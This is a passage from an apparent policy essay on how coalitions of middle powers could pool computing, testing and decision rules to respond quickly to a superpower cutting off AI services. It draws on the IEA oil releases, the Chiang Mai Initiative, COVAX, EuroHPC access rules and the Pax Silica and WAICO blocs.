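Most of the delay in 2011 came before anyone asked the members to act. The IEA watched the war in Libya from February, but serious talks began only after OPEC, the oil exporters' group, failed on 8 June to agree to raise production. Glick reports in *A Look at the IEA 2011 Release of Strategic Oil Reserves* that governments then had 48 hours to reply. All 28 had to approve, but fewer than half released any of their own stocks. A small country could say yes while giving up almost nothing, which makes unanimity much easier to reach than it is for a battlegroup.

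The 2026 release was by far the largest. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait in 2025, and exports fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The 32 governments met on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day to release 400 million barrels (IEA 2026). Japan said it would start on 16 March (Argus Media's *IEA to release 400mn bl oil from stocks* (2026)), while American and European stocks would follow from the end of the month.

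President Macron said the release equalled about 20 days of normal exports through the strait, according to Newsday (2026). Members took much longer to deliver the oil than to agree on the release. They had released 349 million barrels by early November and expected to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*. Deliveries up to November averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day, or 8 percent of the initial loss in exports through the strait. The pool softened the shock while exports recovered, but it could not have replaced them.

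Oil is easy to release because governments sell it instead of giving it away, no soldiers' lives are at risk, and a price rise hurts every member at once. A cut-off of AI models would also hurt every member at once, which suggests that governments would be more willing to use a reserve of computing power than a battlegroup. Unlike selling oil, lending computers for a month does not use up the reserve.

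The 2026 release did not restrain the United States, though, and may have done the opposite. The United States, the largest member, had helped to start the war, and its allies then released reserves to hold down fuel prices, including in America. In the earlier notation, they reduced *C*, the cost to the United States of its own action. The United States itself supplied 172 million of the 426 million barrels that members had committed in March (IEA (2026)). If allies had withheld their share to press for an end to the war, they would have raised prices for their own voters too.

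The United States also pressed its allies to use more of their reserves. Before the midterm elections in November, the Trump administration wanted them to release diesel and threatened to restrict American diesel exports. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude oil and fuel over four months, and said its members would not ban diesel exports to one another (The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released*). The European Commission insisted on staying within the amount agreed in March, and analysts at JP Morgan thought the deal mostly sped up deliveries that members had already promised, according to Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟*. The allies agreed to release oil somewhat sooner and, if the schedules hold, slightly more of it.

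### The Chiang Mai Initiative

When a country runs short of dollars, its banks and companies can't repay foreign loans and its currency can collapse. This happened across East Asia in 1997 and 1998. South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded spending cuts, high interest rates and bank closures in return. In 2000 the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with China, Japan and South Korea, agreed in Chiang Mai, Thailand, to help each other instead. They set up *swap lines*, under which one central bank lends dollars to another in exchange for the borrower's currency, and the two later swap back.

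South Korea needed dollars again in 2008. Its banks had taken out many short-term dollar loans, and foreign lenders stopped renewing them after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. By late October the won had lost more than a third of its value since the start of the year. South Korea had swap lines under the Chiang Mai Initiative, but it could draw only 20 percent of them without agreeing to an IMF programme. After 1997 no Korean government wanted to be seen going back to the IMF.

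On 29 October, 44 days after Lehman's collapse, the US Federal Reserve offered South Korea a $30 billion swap line with no IMF programme attached. This was more than all of South Korea's Chiang Mai lines combined. The won jumped the next day, before South Korea had borrowed anything, and its central bank eventually drew about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve can create dollars, whereas Asian lenders had to lend from their own reserves, which they might have needed themselves in the same crisis.

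On 24 March 2010 the members replaced their bilateral lines with a single agreement worth $120 billion, and they later doubled it to $240 billion. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the members' economies, wrote in 2026 that they had never activated it. The share that a country can borrow without an IMF programme has risen from 20 percent to 40 percent, according to AMRO's *Empowering Financial Security* (2025).

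The pool's total is much larger than what any one country could borrow. South Korea has committed $38.4 billion and can borrow up to the same amount, but only about $15.4 billion of that without the IMF. In March 2020, when the pandemic caused another dollar shortage, the Federal Reserve offered South Korea $60 billion. Smaller members can borrow far less from the pool. When Laos's currency lost about a third of its value in 2022, Laos could have borrowed only about $300 million, including $120 million without IMF conditions. It got more relief by postponing debt payments to China.

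Members also keep their own reserves, rather than putting money in a joint account, and promise to lend when one of them asks. They are considering a fund of *paid-in capital*, which they would hand over in advance (AMRO, 2026). In 2025 they approved a facility that lends without conditions to members hit by sudden shocks, according to The Vibes' *Japan, China, South Korea, ASEAN enhance regional financial safety net*. It can lend in renminbi as well as dollars, and the state-owned China Daily quoted experts who called it a "powerful counterweight" to American pressure. Using it in place of American money would reduce members' dependence on the Federal Reserve. But so far, the one member that has twice seriously needed dollars has turned to Washington both times.

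The pandemic credit lines that the euro area's rescue fund and its Latin American counterpart opened in 2020 also went unused (AMRO, 2026). Some of this is good news, because countries that can borrow cheaply from investors don't need a rescue fund. But South Korea did need help in 2008, and the conditions and small size of its own region's pool gave it good reasons to look elsewhere.

### COVAX

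COVAX pooled money to buy Covid-19 vaccines. The vaccine fund Gavi, the World Health Organization and the research funder CEPI set it up in 2020, and about 190 countries and territories joined. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer members. COVAX would order from many manufacturers at once to spread the risk of some vaccines failing. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

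COVAX's managers could sign contracts without a vote of the members, so they did not have the battlegroups' problem, but governments with more money had already gone to the manufacturers. The United States and Britain both made deals for AstraZeneca's vaccine in May 2020, before COVAX was operating. Oxfam calculated that by September, countries with 13 percent of the world's population had reserved 51 percent of the doses promised by the leading developers. Many of these countries also belonged to COVAX or funded it. They never formally left the pool, but they bought doses for themselves first, which took much of the supply COVAX was counting on.

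Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, 78 days later. It was relying mainly on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021 infections in India surged and the government stopped exports. On 25 March Gavi told members to expect delays in March and April (*COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines*, 2021), but the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November.

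The effect on supply was immediate. COVAX had expected more than 100 million doses from the Serum Institute by May, but by early April it had received about 18 million, according to Health Issues India's *COVAX facility reaches over 100 countries as India reaffirms commitment* (2021). Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, later put the shortfall at 150 million doses and expected it to reach 190 million within a month (Devex's *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule*). India was a member of COVAX, but thousands of Indians were dying every day, so the government gave its own people priority, and COVAX had no way to change that decision.

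In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. It blamed production problems at other factories and slow regulatory approvals as well as export restrictions. By then 80 percent of the 5.5 billion doses given worldwide had gone to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, according to Devex's *COVAX reduces end of year forecast figures*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) found in October that COVAX had supplied just 5 percent of all doses. Some of COVAX's doses arrived with so little notice, or so close to expiry, that governments returned them or threw them away.

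COVAX aimed to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not deliver its billionth until 15 January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion, including about three-quarters of all the doses that low-income countries received. Those countries would have done far worse without it. But the doses came late, after richer countries had met most of their own needs and begun to donate their surplus. A joint AI project that had money but bought all its chips from one foreign company would be in a similar position if that company's government put domestic customers first.

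### The pools compared

| Pool and occasion | What members had pooled | Whose consent it needed | Time to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU battlegroups, Central African Republic, 2014 | Two units of 1,500 soldiers | Every EU government | Never acted; a substitute force took 146 days | No battlegroup has deployed |
| UN standby register, Rwanda, 1994 | Units listed by 19 governments | Each contributing government | About 5 months, using other troops | None of the 19 contributed |
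| SHIRBRIG, Ethiopia and Eritrea, 2000 | A brigade that had trained together | Each contributing government | About 3 months | Deployed, then handed over |
| IEA, Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | At least 90 days of net oil imports | All 32 governments | 11 days to decide, nearly a year to deliver | 349 million barrels released by early November |
| Chiang Mai, South Korea, 2008 | Bilateral swap lines | The lenders, and the IMF for 80 percent | Never acted; the Federal Reserve took 44 days | Pool still unused in 2026 |
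| COVAX, 2021 | Money and orders for vaccines | Its managers, then suppliers and their governments | First delivery 78 days after Britain's first dose | About half its target by the deadline |

Countries released pooled oil even though the decision required unanimity, and COVAX fell short even though it had no such requirement. The pools that worked best held something their members already controlled, and were used either in an emergency that hurt the contributors themselves or for a mission that required little of them. But the cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference mattered. For instance, oil is both safer to contribute than soldiers and more useful to the contributor.

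There are also very few cases, and all are well known, partly because some failed so badly. Pools that work quietly are less likely to be included. The battlegroups' record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if the EU had a 45 percent chance of using one on each suitable occasion, it would still refuse five times in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵). The governments' stated reasons for refusing are stronger evidence than the number of refusals.

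None of these pools was created to restrain a superpower. The United States belonged to the IEA, supported COVAX from early 2021, and had no reason to stop European soldiers from going to Congo. Members of an AI pool that opposed the United States would need more resolve than members of these pools did, so this record probably overstates *p* for that purpose. It may understate *p* for protection, because a government whose own hospitals had lost their software would have a much stronger reason to act than European governments had in the Central African Republic.

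A pool can also succeed without being used, if its existence deters the event it was built for. This is most plausible for oil. The IEA's members built up their stocks after the embargo of 1973, and Arab producers have not tried a similar embargo against them since. Those producers also came to depend on the income and faced more competition, so the stocks were probably only one reason. The IEA argues in an old fact sheet that its readiness calmed the market before the Iraq War in 2003, when it released no oil.

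The case that Chiang Mai deters speculators is weaker. Investors might hesitate to bet against a currency whose central bank can borrow from its neighbours, and AMRO says the pool supports confidence. But AMRO also puts the region's total resources for fighting a crisis at more than $8.6 trillion, and the pool's $240 billion is less than 3 percent of that. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the members' own reserves. The deterrence argument fails completely for the battlegroups, because the crises they were meant for kept happening and no rebel commander in Congo or Mali had reason to expect a battlegroup to be sent.

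## What lets a pool act quickly

Even a pool whose members are willing to use it can act too late, and speed matters most against sudden cut-offs. If a powerful state's action lasts *A* days, and the pool responds after *T* days with a measure that imposes a loss of *m* a day until the action ends, the total loss *L* is *m*(*A* − *T*), or zero if *T* is longer than *A*. The June order lasted eighteen days, so the United States would have lost nothing from a response on day nineteen. Against a two-year training programme, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could take its full fifteen months and still leave nine months of penalties.

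### Three clocks

It takes years to build a pool's capacity, weeks to move it from ordinary to urgent use, and days to decide to do so.

In March 2025 EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, chose Poznań in Poland as the site of an AI centre called PIAST. Axner (2026) listed the centre's computer as still "in preparation" the following January. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page, the decision to invite bids for the computer came out in November 2026, twenty months after the site was chosen. Governments also took six months to agree to the Commission's July 2025 proposal to let EuroHPC support AI gigafactories.

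Converting a supercomputer is quicker but still awkward, because these machines normally work through a queue of research jobs. Before one could serve hospitals, staff would have to stop those jobs, load a model, install software that answers requests as they arrive, and connect the users. *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making*, a white paper from the European supercomputing association ETP4HPC, concluded that computing centres did not adequately support prompt decisions. It recommended secure access at short notice and software that can interrupt running jobs. Weather services avoid the problem by keeping their own machines, but few governments would pay for computers to sit idle until an emergency.

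In a crisis, a pool can shorten only the conversion and the decision. It can also overlap them if staff start loading the model while governments are still deciding.

### The arithmetic of consent

A pool's decision rule largely determines how quickly it can decide. Suppose each member has a 90 percent chance of consenting in time, whatever the others do. All members will consent in time 35 percent of the time in a pool of ten (0.9¹⁰), but only 6 percent of the time in a pool of 27 (0.9²⁷). If the pool of ten needs only six members to consent, it can act more than 99 percent of the time.

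Unanimity is slow even when everyone intends to say yes. Suppose replies take five days on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which most come early and a few take much longer. With *n* members, the average wait for the last reply is

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) days,

or about 15 days for ten members and 19 for 27. A majority arrives much sooner, after about four days in either case. Going from ten members to 27 adds only five days to the wait for unanimity, while halving the average reply time would halve the whole wait. Officials on call with instructions agreed in advance might therefore help more than a smaller membership would.

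Both calculations assume that governments act independently, but they read the same news and fear the same retaliation. Suppose instead that eight crises in ten are clear, and each member consents with probability 0.99, while the other two are divisive and the probability falls to 0.54. Each member still consents 90 percent of the time overall, but the results change:

| Rule | Independent members | Members who react to the same crisis |
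|---|---|---|
| All of 10 | 35% | 72% |
| All of 27 | 6% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 | More than 99% | 90% |

When members react to events in the same way, unanimity is much easier to reach and majorities are slightly less reliable. This helps explain how 32 governments could agree to release oil in 2026. But if every member fears American retaliation, they may all refuse to act, and no voting rule will help.

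### Which members slow a pool down

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people or institutions have to agree and as their preferences move further apart. But adding one whose preferences lie between those of the others makes no difference.

For example, possible responses to a cut-off might range from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (withholding all chip supplies). Existing policy is at 2, and each member accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than existing policy is. If three members have ideals of 4, 6 and 9, the strongest response they can agree on is 6, because the member at 4 will accept nothing higher. Adding a fourth member at 5 wouldn't change that limit, but adding one at 2.5 would halve it, because that member would accept nothing above 3.

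A coalition can therefore add like-minded countries with little downside except the wait for their replies, but a single country that depends heavily on the United States could set the limit for everyone. The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. With the original three members, a bold director could propose just under 6 and a cautious one 3, and both proposals would pass.

### Five ways to shorten the wait

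An *automatic trigger* lets a pool act without having to make a decision during the crisis. Caribbean governments share an insurance fund, CCRIF, that pays within 14 days when measurements of wind, rain or earthquakes pass agreed thresholds. But a measurement can miss the damage. Jamaica had a separate disaster bond that paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, because the air pressure had not fallen far enough, but paid the full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. A trigger can also fire when there is no emergency. If a real emergency occurs on one day in a thousand and the trigger misfires on 1 percent of ordinary days, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. Triggers suit a cut-off of AI services, which is easy to measure, much better than a model's dangerous abilities, which are not.

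Members can instead *delegate the decision to a director*. The World Health Organization's members let its director-general declare an international health emergency after taking expert advice. The director-general declared one over Ebola on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries. With delegation, only one person has to agree, but a director who depends on the members for money and reappointment may still hesitate.

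Under a rule of *acting unless a majority objects*, silence counts as consent. Since 2011, when the European Commission recommends fining a euro country for an excessive deficit, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. The fixed deadline avoids waiting for the slowest government, but it can bind governments that have not made up their minds. The rule also puts more pressure on whoever makes the proposal. In the first serious cases, in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

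*Settling costs in advance* would avoid the kind of quarrel over money that held back the EU's battlegroups. Members of an AI pool would agree who pays for electricity and staff, and how to compensate scientists whose work stops. They would also have to fund a reserve they might never need, and a country that paid nothing extra in a crisis might ask for help too readily.

Rehearsals reveal practical faults such as expired passwords and unreachable officials, but they use machine time and may show an adversary where the pool is weak. They may also reveal that a member never meant to contribute. That would be useful for the other members to know, but it gives the unwilling member a reason to avoid the exercise.

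### Why fast mandates are narrow

Each of these remedies takes some control away from the members. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins and colleagues treat delegation as a conditional grant of authority that governments can take back. Because an international body may pursue its own aims, governments limit it through narrow instructions, reporting duties and control of its budget. The more the members disagree, the more each has to fear from a director who might side with the others.

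As a result, the fastest pools tend to have the narrowest mandates. After the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization created an emergency fund from which its officials can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, but member states have not given anyone at the organization the power to close a border.

The European Central Bank is a partial exception. On the evening of 18 March 2020, its governing council agreed to buy €750 billion of bonds. The council decides by majority, and its members may not take instructions from governments. However, the bank has a narrow main task, keeping prices stable, and the countries involved share a currency and had spent years negotiating the bank's powers.

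Keeping vetoes also has advantages. A director who could quickly cut off an enemy without members' consent could also cut off a member. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single country to withhold a joint model from everyone else. They still want rapid decisions, and warn that precedents such as CERN and Airbus would need significant changes to keep pace with AI.

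Members of an AI pool could decide which actions need a vote. A director might lend computers to members and warn them of danger without asking anyone, but need a vote to withhold chips. Governments would probably accept this, since lending computers carries little risk. But the pool would then be slower to constrain a powerful state than to protect its members.

### Turning EuroHPC's computers to an emergency

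The Commission and each member country have one representative on EuroHPC's Governing Board. Ducznal, in *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*, counted 37 countries in December 2025, before Canada joined. Under the founding regulation of 2021, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission casts half the votes on behalf of the EU. It must agree to every decision, and the votes needed from the countries depend on the subject:

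| Decision | Support needed from the countries |
|---|---|
| General rules for using the EU's share of machine time | Half of them, with absentees counted as opposed |
| Choosing sites for new machines | 55 percent of the EU members, with 65 percent of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine | Half the national votes, weighted by what each country contributed to it |

If the Commission and each country independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, as assumed earlier, at least half the countries would almost always agree. The Board would then act about 90 percent of the time, because its action would depend mainly on the Commission's consent.

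In an emergency, the Board may not need to vote. Under the same regulation, EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" when the EU requests it for crisis management or for cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. The Board sets the conditions beforehand, so on paper the decision could take a day.

The power appears among the rules for the EU's own share of machine time, so it covers only that share, which can't exceed half of any machine. The host country and its partners control the rest, so Germany would have to volunteer the other half of JUPITER. The EU's half would be about 12,000 chips, enough to answer fewer than 100,000 requests at once.

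The gigafactories will be harder to redirect. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment and requires member countries to at least match it. Funders get machine time in proportion to their contributions, so if the EU paid its maximum and the countries only matched it, governments would control 34,000 chips at a site with 100,000, and the companies running the site would control the other 66,000. The Board still has to set rules for security-related use of the EU's share, by the same majority it needs to choose sites.

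Without the emergency power, applicants would have to use the ordinary routes. The first three routes below come from EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) and the others from a presentation by Cordova Morey:

| Route | Intended for | Time to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies, up to 5,000 chip-hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies, up to 50,000 chip-hours | 4 working days |
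| Large Scale | Companies, up to 2.4 million chip-hours | About 2 weeks after a deadline |
| AI for Science | Researchers and public authorities | 1-month review |
| Regular | Large research projects | 4-month review |
| Extreme Scale | The largest research projects | 6-month review |

A Fast Lane award could run one copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model on 25 chips for 83 days. But EuroHPC JU reserves the industrial routes for companies, so a public hospital would probably have to apply through AI for Science and wait a month.

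EuroHPC can also give computing time to projects that it considers strategic for the EU. Destination Earth, which is building a digital replica of the planet, asked to renew its access on 1 October 2024. The Board approved the request 57 days later, according to EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024). The project received 5 percent of the EU's computing time, half of what is available for strategic projects. The request was not urgent, because the existing award ran until the end of the year, but even an established project had to pass two assessments and wait for a Board meeting.

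Conversion would probably take longer than an emergency decision. If staff had to choose a model, write the software and connect hospitals from scratch, two to four weeks seems a reasonable guess, and the June cut-off might have ended before they finished. If they had already installed and tested everything, they might need only a few days. Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center's *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper* (2024) proposes a protocol for urgent access to Europe's top machines and a way to finance it. Those proposals would be a good place to start.

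### Sending a joint safety team

A team of testers needs access to the model, staff with security clearances and a secure place to work. It can arrange all three at once, so testing can start once the last one is ready. If access takes 3 days, clearances 120, the site 90 and the tests 10, the team will report after 130 days. A team that already had cleared staff and a secure site could report after 13.

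Security clearances are harder to arrange for an international team, because governments do not automatically trust one another's vetting or share classified information. Members could agree on common standards in advance, or let one country's institute test on behalf of everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute already has the staff, but if it did the testing, other members would have to rely on Britain's access and its decisions about what to share.

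Contracts could promise testers access to a new model within, say, three days of a request, but no decision rule inside the pool can remove the veto held by the developer's government.

Some useful work needs no special access. In June, testers could have checked whether older public models found the flaws in the Amazon report. Suppose that took five days. If ten governments then had to approve publication unanimously, the result would have appeared after about 20 days, when the ban had already ended. A majority vote would have allowed publication after about nine days, and a director free to publish could have released the result after five days.

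### A checklist and a drill

Before relying on a pool in an emergency, its members should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who can order a response at night or on a weekend, and who replaces that person?
2. What event allows them to act, and who confirms that it has happened?
3. Which computing jobs stop, and who compensates their owners?
4. Which model is already installed, and who has tested it?
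5. Which hospitals and utilities connect first?
6. Which testers have clearances that every member accepts, and where will they work?
7. Who can publish a finding without asking the members?
8. When do the emergency powers expire?

An unannounced drill would show whether the answers work. It could begin on a Friday at 11:21 p.m. in Brussels, the time the June order reached Anthropic. Organisers would declare a pretend cut-off and ask EuroHPC's director for the EU's half of JUPITER for 72 hours. Hospitals and a water company in several countries would then try to work normally using an installed open-weight model. Meanwhile, testers would receive a report of a jailbreak and have to publish a finding.

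The 864,000 chip-hours of machine time would cost about $1.7 million at $2 an hour. Organisers would record when the director gave the order, when the first job stopped, when the first hospital got a usable answer and when each government replied. The reply times would show whether five days is a realistic average and whether governments tend to delay together. In a second drill, one government could secretly agree to object and another to stay silent, to test whether the pool still acted within eighteen days.

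## Whether a powerful state can split or starve the pool

In a real dispute, the United States or China could pay or threaten a government to make it object, whereas in a drill the objecting government is only playing a part. A powerful state can disable a pool without defeating every member. It can win over enough members to make the others give up, or cut off something the whole pool buys from outside, such as chips.

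### The price of breaking up a pool

Suppose ten countries form a pool and each gains €5 billion from it, provided at least eight of them stay. A member that expects the pool to survive will want at least €5 billion to leave, so an opponent could break up the pool by offering slightly more than that to three members. It would spend about €15 billion to destroy €50 billion of value. The three that left would be no worse off, but the other seven would lose €35 billion between them.

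If the pool could carry on with five members, the opponent would have to win over six, at a cost of about €30 billion. For a pool of *n* members that needs *k* of them to survive and is worth *g* to each, the cost of breaking it up is

(*n* − *k* + 1) × *g*.

New members make a pool harder to break only if it could manage without them. If it comes to depend on what each newcomer brings, the number of members it needs (*k*) rises along with the total (*n*), and the pool is no harder to break than before.

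The opponent may pay much less than this, because members who expect others to leave will accept less to leave themselves. Staying is worth only €1 billion to a member that thinks the pool has a 20 percent chance of surviving, so the opponent could get three such members to leave for about €3 billion in total.

Economists have studied the same problem in exclusive contracts, in which customers promise not to buy from a seller's rivals. A monopolist can use these contracts to keep out a competitor that needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley pointed out that all customers would gain from competition, but a customer who expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing. The monopolist can then get them to sign for very little money.

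In a reply published in 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that the monopolist can succeed even when customers trust one another enough to all refuse, if it offers them different terms or approaches them one at a time. Suppose an opponent approaches the ten countries in turn, and everyone knows it would spend €15 billion if it had to. If the first seven refused, it would pay the last three €5 billion each and the pool would collapse. The seventh country can foresee this, so it would accept a token payment rather than refuse and get nothing. The same reasoning applies to the sixth country and to each one before it. The opponent therefore wins over the first three for almost nothing and never has to spend the €15 billion.

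Real governments also weigh their promises to one another and the risk that voters will punish them for selling out. The loyal members could also spend part of the €35 billion they stand to lose on outbidding the opponent. But they would have to agree within days on who pays, while the opponent can decide alone.

### Making it expensive to leave

Suppose the €5 billion is each member's gain after contributing €3 billion. If the contribution is due later, a member that leaves saves it, so the opponent has to offer only €5 billion. If the member has already paid and can't get the money back, staying is worth €8 billion to it, and the opponent has to offer that much. A €4 billion penalty for leaving would raise the price to €12 billion.

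A collapsed pool probably couldn't collect a penalty for leaving, so a member that expected a collapse would ignore the penalty. To avoid this, each member could deposit €4 billion with a bank that would refuse to return it to any member that left, even if the pool then failed. Even the most pessimistic member would then demand at least €4 billion to leave. But the bank would have to be out of the opponent's reach, and few large banks are out of reach of American sanctions.

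| Arrangement | Members to win over | Cost if they expect the pool to survive | Cost if they expect it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pay later, and the pool needs eight | 3 | €15 billion | Almost nothing |
| Members pay €3 billion each in advance | 3 | €24 billion | Almost nothing |
| They also deposit €4 billion each | 3 | €36 billion | €12 billion |
| As above, but the pool needs only five | 6 | €72 billion | €24 billion |

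Paying in advance also makes the last row more realistic, because a pool that already has its money and chips can keep operating after losing several members.

Leicht's frontier project would also take most contributions in advance. He imagines the United States offering one close ally, such as Britain, huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that the ally would refuse. He thinks it would be very dangerous to admit half-committed countries early and lose them later, so he would start with a smaller group and charge latecomers more to join.

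Cautious governments may refuse to join a pool with heavy exit penalties. Such penalties work better against bribes than against threats. If the United States threatened a member with trade losses of €20 billion, the member would leave even if it had to forfeit €12 billion, and the United States would lose very little if the threat worked. No deposit could keep a country in the pool if it feared for its defence. Britain's nuclear submarines, for example, carry missiles from a stock that the United States maintains.

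### Pressures already visible

Some forms of American pressure could hit a whole pool at once. Brookings expects that Washington, besides putting conditions on chip licences, might tighten the cloud contract terms that limit what customers can do with rented computers. An American cloud company might then have to ask European customers whether they were working on the joint project.

The United States could also put pressure on particular members through its security ties with them or through tariffs. Brookings mentions Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds. The administration has applied it to semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. Such tariffs would hurt Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands far more than Canada or France, so the members would disagree about whether the pool was worth the cost.

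Brookings recommends that a coalition jointly buy and store advanced chips, and write software that can move between suppliers. Stored chips would let the pool replace broken parts, but not keep up with the frontier for long. Japan's Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so a full set of spares for even that one mid-sized project would be a large purchase.

The most explicit warning so far is the letter the State Department drafted for the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity. In it, the department would have told them to "choose deliberately", and it treated membership of Pax Silica, the American AI supply-chain coalition, as incompatible with conflicting initiatives. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes another line from the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official told Reuters that countries "can't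 have it both ways".

Whether or not the department sent the letter, it took much the same position publicly in October. According to Business Standard, it said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision.

Brookings warns that the draft's objection to "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a pool unconnected to Beijing, because the draft did not name China. I found no sign that the department had such a pool in mind, and the timing suggests it was concerned about China's new AI organisation. Still, vague wording can be useful to a powerful state. A Japanese or German minister unsure whether a joint project counted as duplicative might ask Washington before joining, which would give Washington a say in the design.

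### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two powerful states have each gathered a group of countries around themselves:

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | China |
| Founded | December 2025, with seven signatories | July 2026, with 29 signatories |
| Size in autumn 2026 | About 25 | 38 |
| Members include | Britain, the EU, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates | Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Vietnam |
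| Form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty organisation with headquarters in Shanghai |
| Main purpose | Supply chains for AI that depend less on China | AI cooperation and governance, with a focus on developing countries |

Pax Silica grew fastest while the United States was withholding Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its allies. The EU, whose entry France had initially opposed, signed on 23 June, eleven days after the order. Two days later, while both models were still switched off, 35 countries signed the statement on AI opportunity in Washington. When The National asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative said that ensuring American dominance and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Governments that had just protested about depending on the United States apparently still thought they were better off inside its coalition.

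A smaller group has since gone further. On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They reaffirmed their cooperation on enforcing policies that protect sensitive technologies, including the means of producing them, and planned five working groups. The declaration sets no penalties. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed it, and all four would be valuable members of a middle-power pool. Neither the EU nor Canada signed. If the United States wanted to split such a pool, the division between signatories and non-signatories would be an obvious place to start.

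WAICO began with a ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The founders included Belarus, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). No G7 or EU country joined (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, 2026), and there were 38 founding members by 9 November (Xinhua). China was the first to ratify the agreement.

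China is also courting members of the American group. Azerbaijan's Zerkalo, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, reported in October that China had invited the European Commission to join WAICO. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that Singapore also has an invitation, which it was still considering in September. In November Singapore announced several AI projects with China, but joining WAICO was not among them. One project matches Singapore's AI testing framework to a Chinese risk-management standard, so companies using both can skip some repeat checks (The Business Times, 2026).

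### Countries that want both

Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June and was in Shanghai for the WAICO ceremony three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country wants technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules. In return, it can offer cheap electricity and minerals that chipmakers need. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan signed a deal worth up to $10 billion this year for data centres involving Nvidia, and that Chinese investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

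The draft letter did not noticeably change Kazakhstan's policy. Four days after Reuters reported on the letter, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO, was more open about its position. A presidential aide said that American chips and models were cutting-edge, that Chinese models were much cheaper, and that his country would like access to both. Indonesia, another WAICO founder, has said much the same.

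In October Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups. The United States may have hesitated to expel it because that would have pushed a supplier of minerals towards China. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such places "swing countries" and thinks China has to court them harder, because the United States already has a network of allies. Japan or Britain would find Kazakhstan's approach difficult to copy, because the United States defends them and so has far more to withdraw.

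### Whether one leader's group can restrain the other

A group led by a powerful state avoids some of the problems that weaken a pool of middle powers. The leader can pay most of the costs and punish members who defect, so an opponent will take a joint response more seriously. For example, American pressure eventually got the Dutch to restrict ASML's exports to China. Together, the members of Pax Silica supply most of the machines, memory and materials that go into advanced AI chips.

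But the restraint on China comes from export controls, most of them older than Pax Silica. They have limited how much computing power China can buy or make, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what it wants to do. China has put more money into its own chip industry, used smuggled chips and imposed controls on rare earths.

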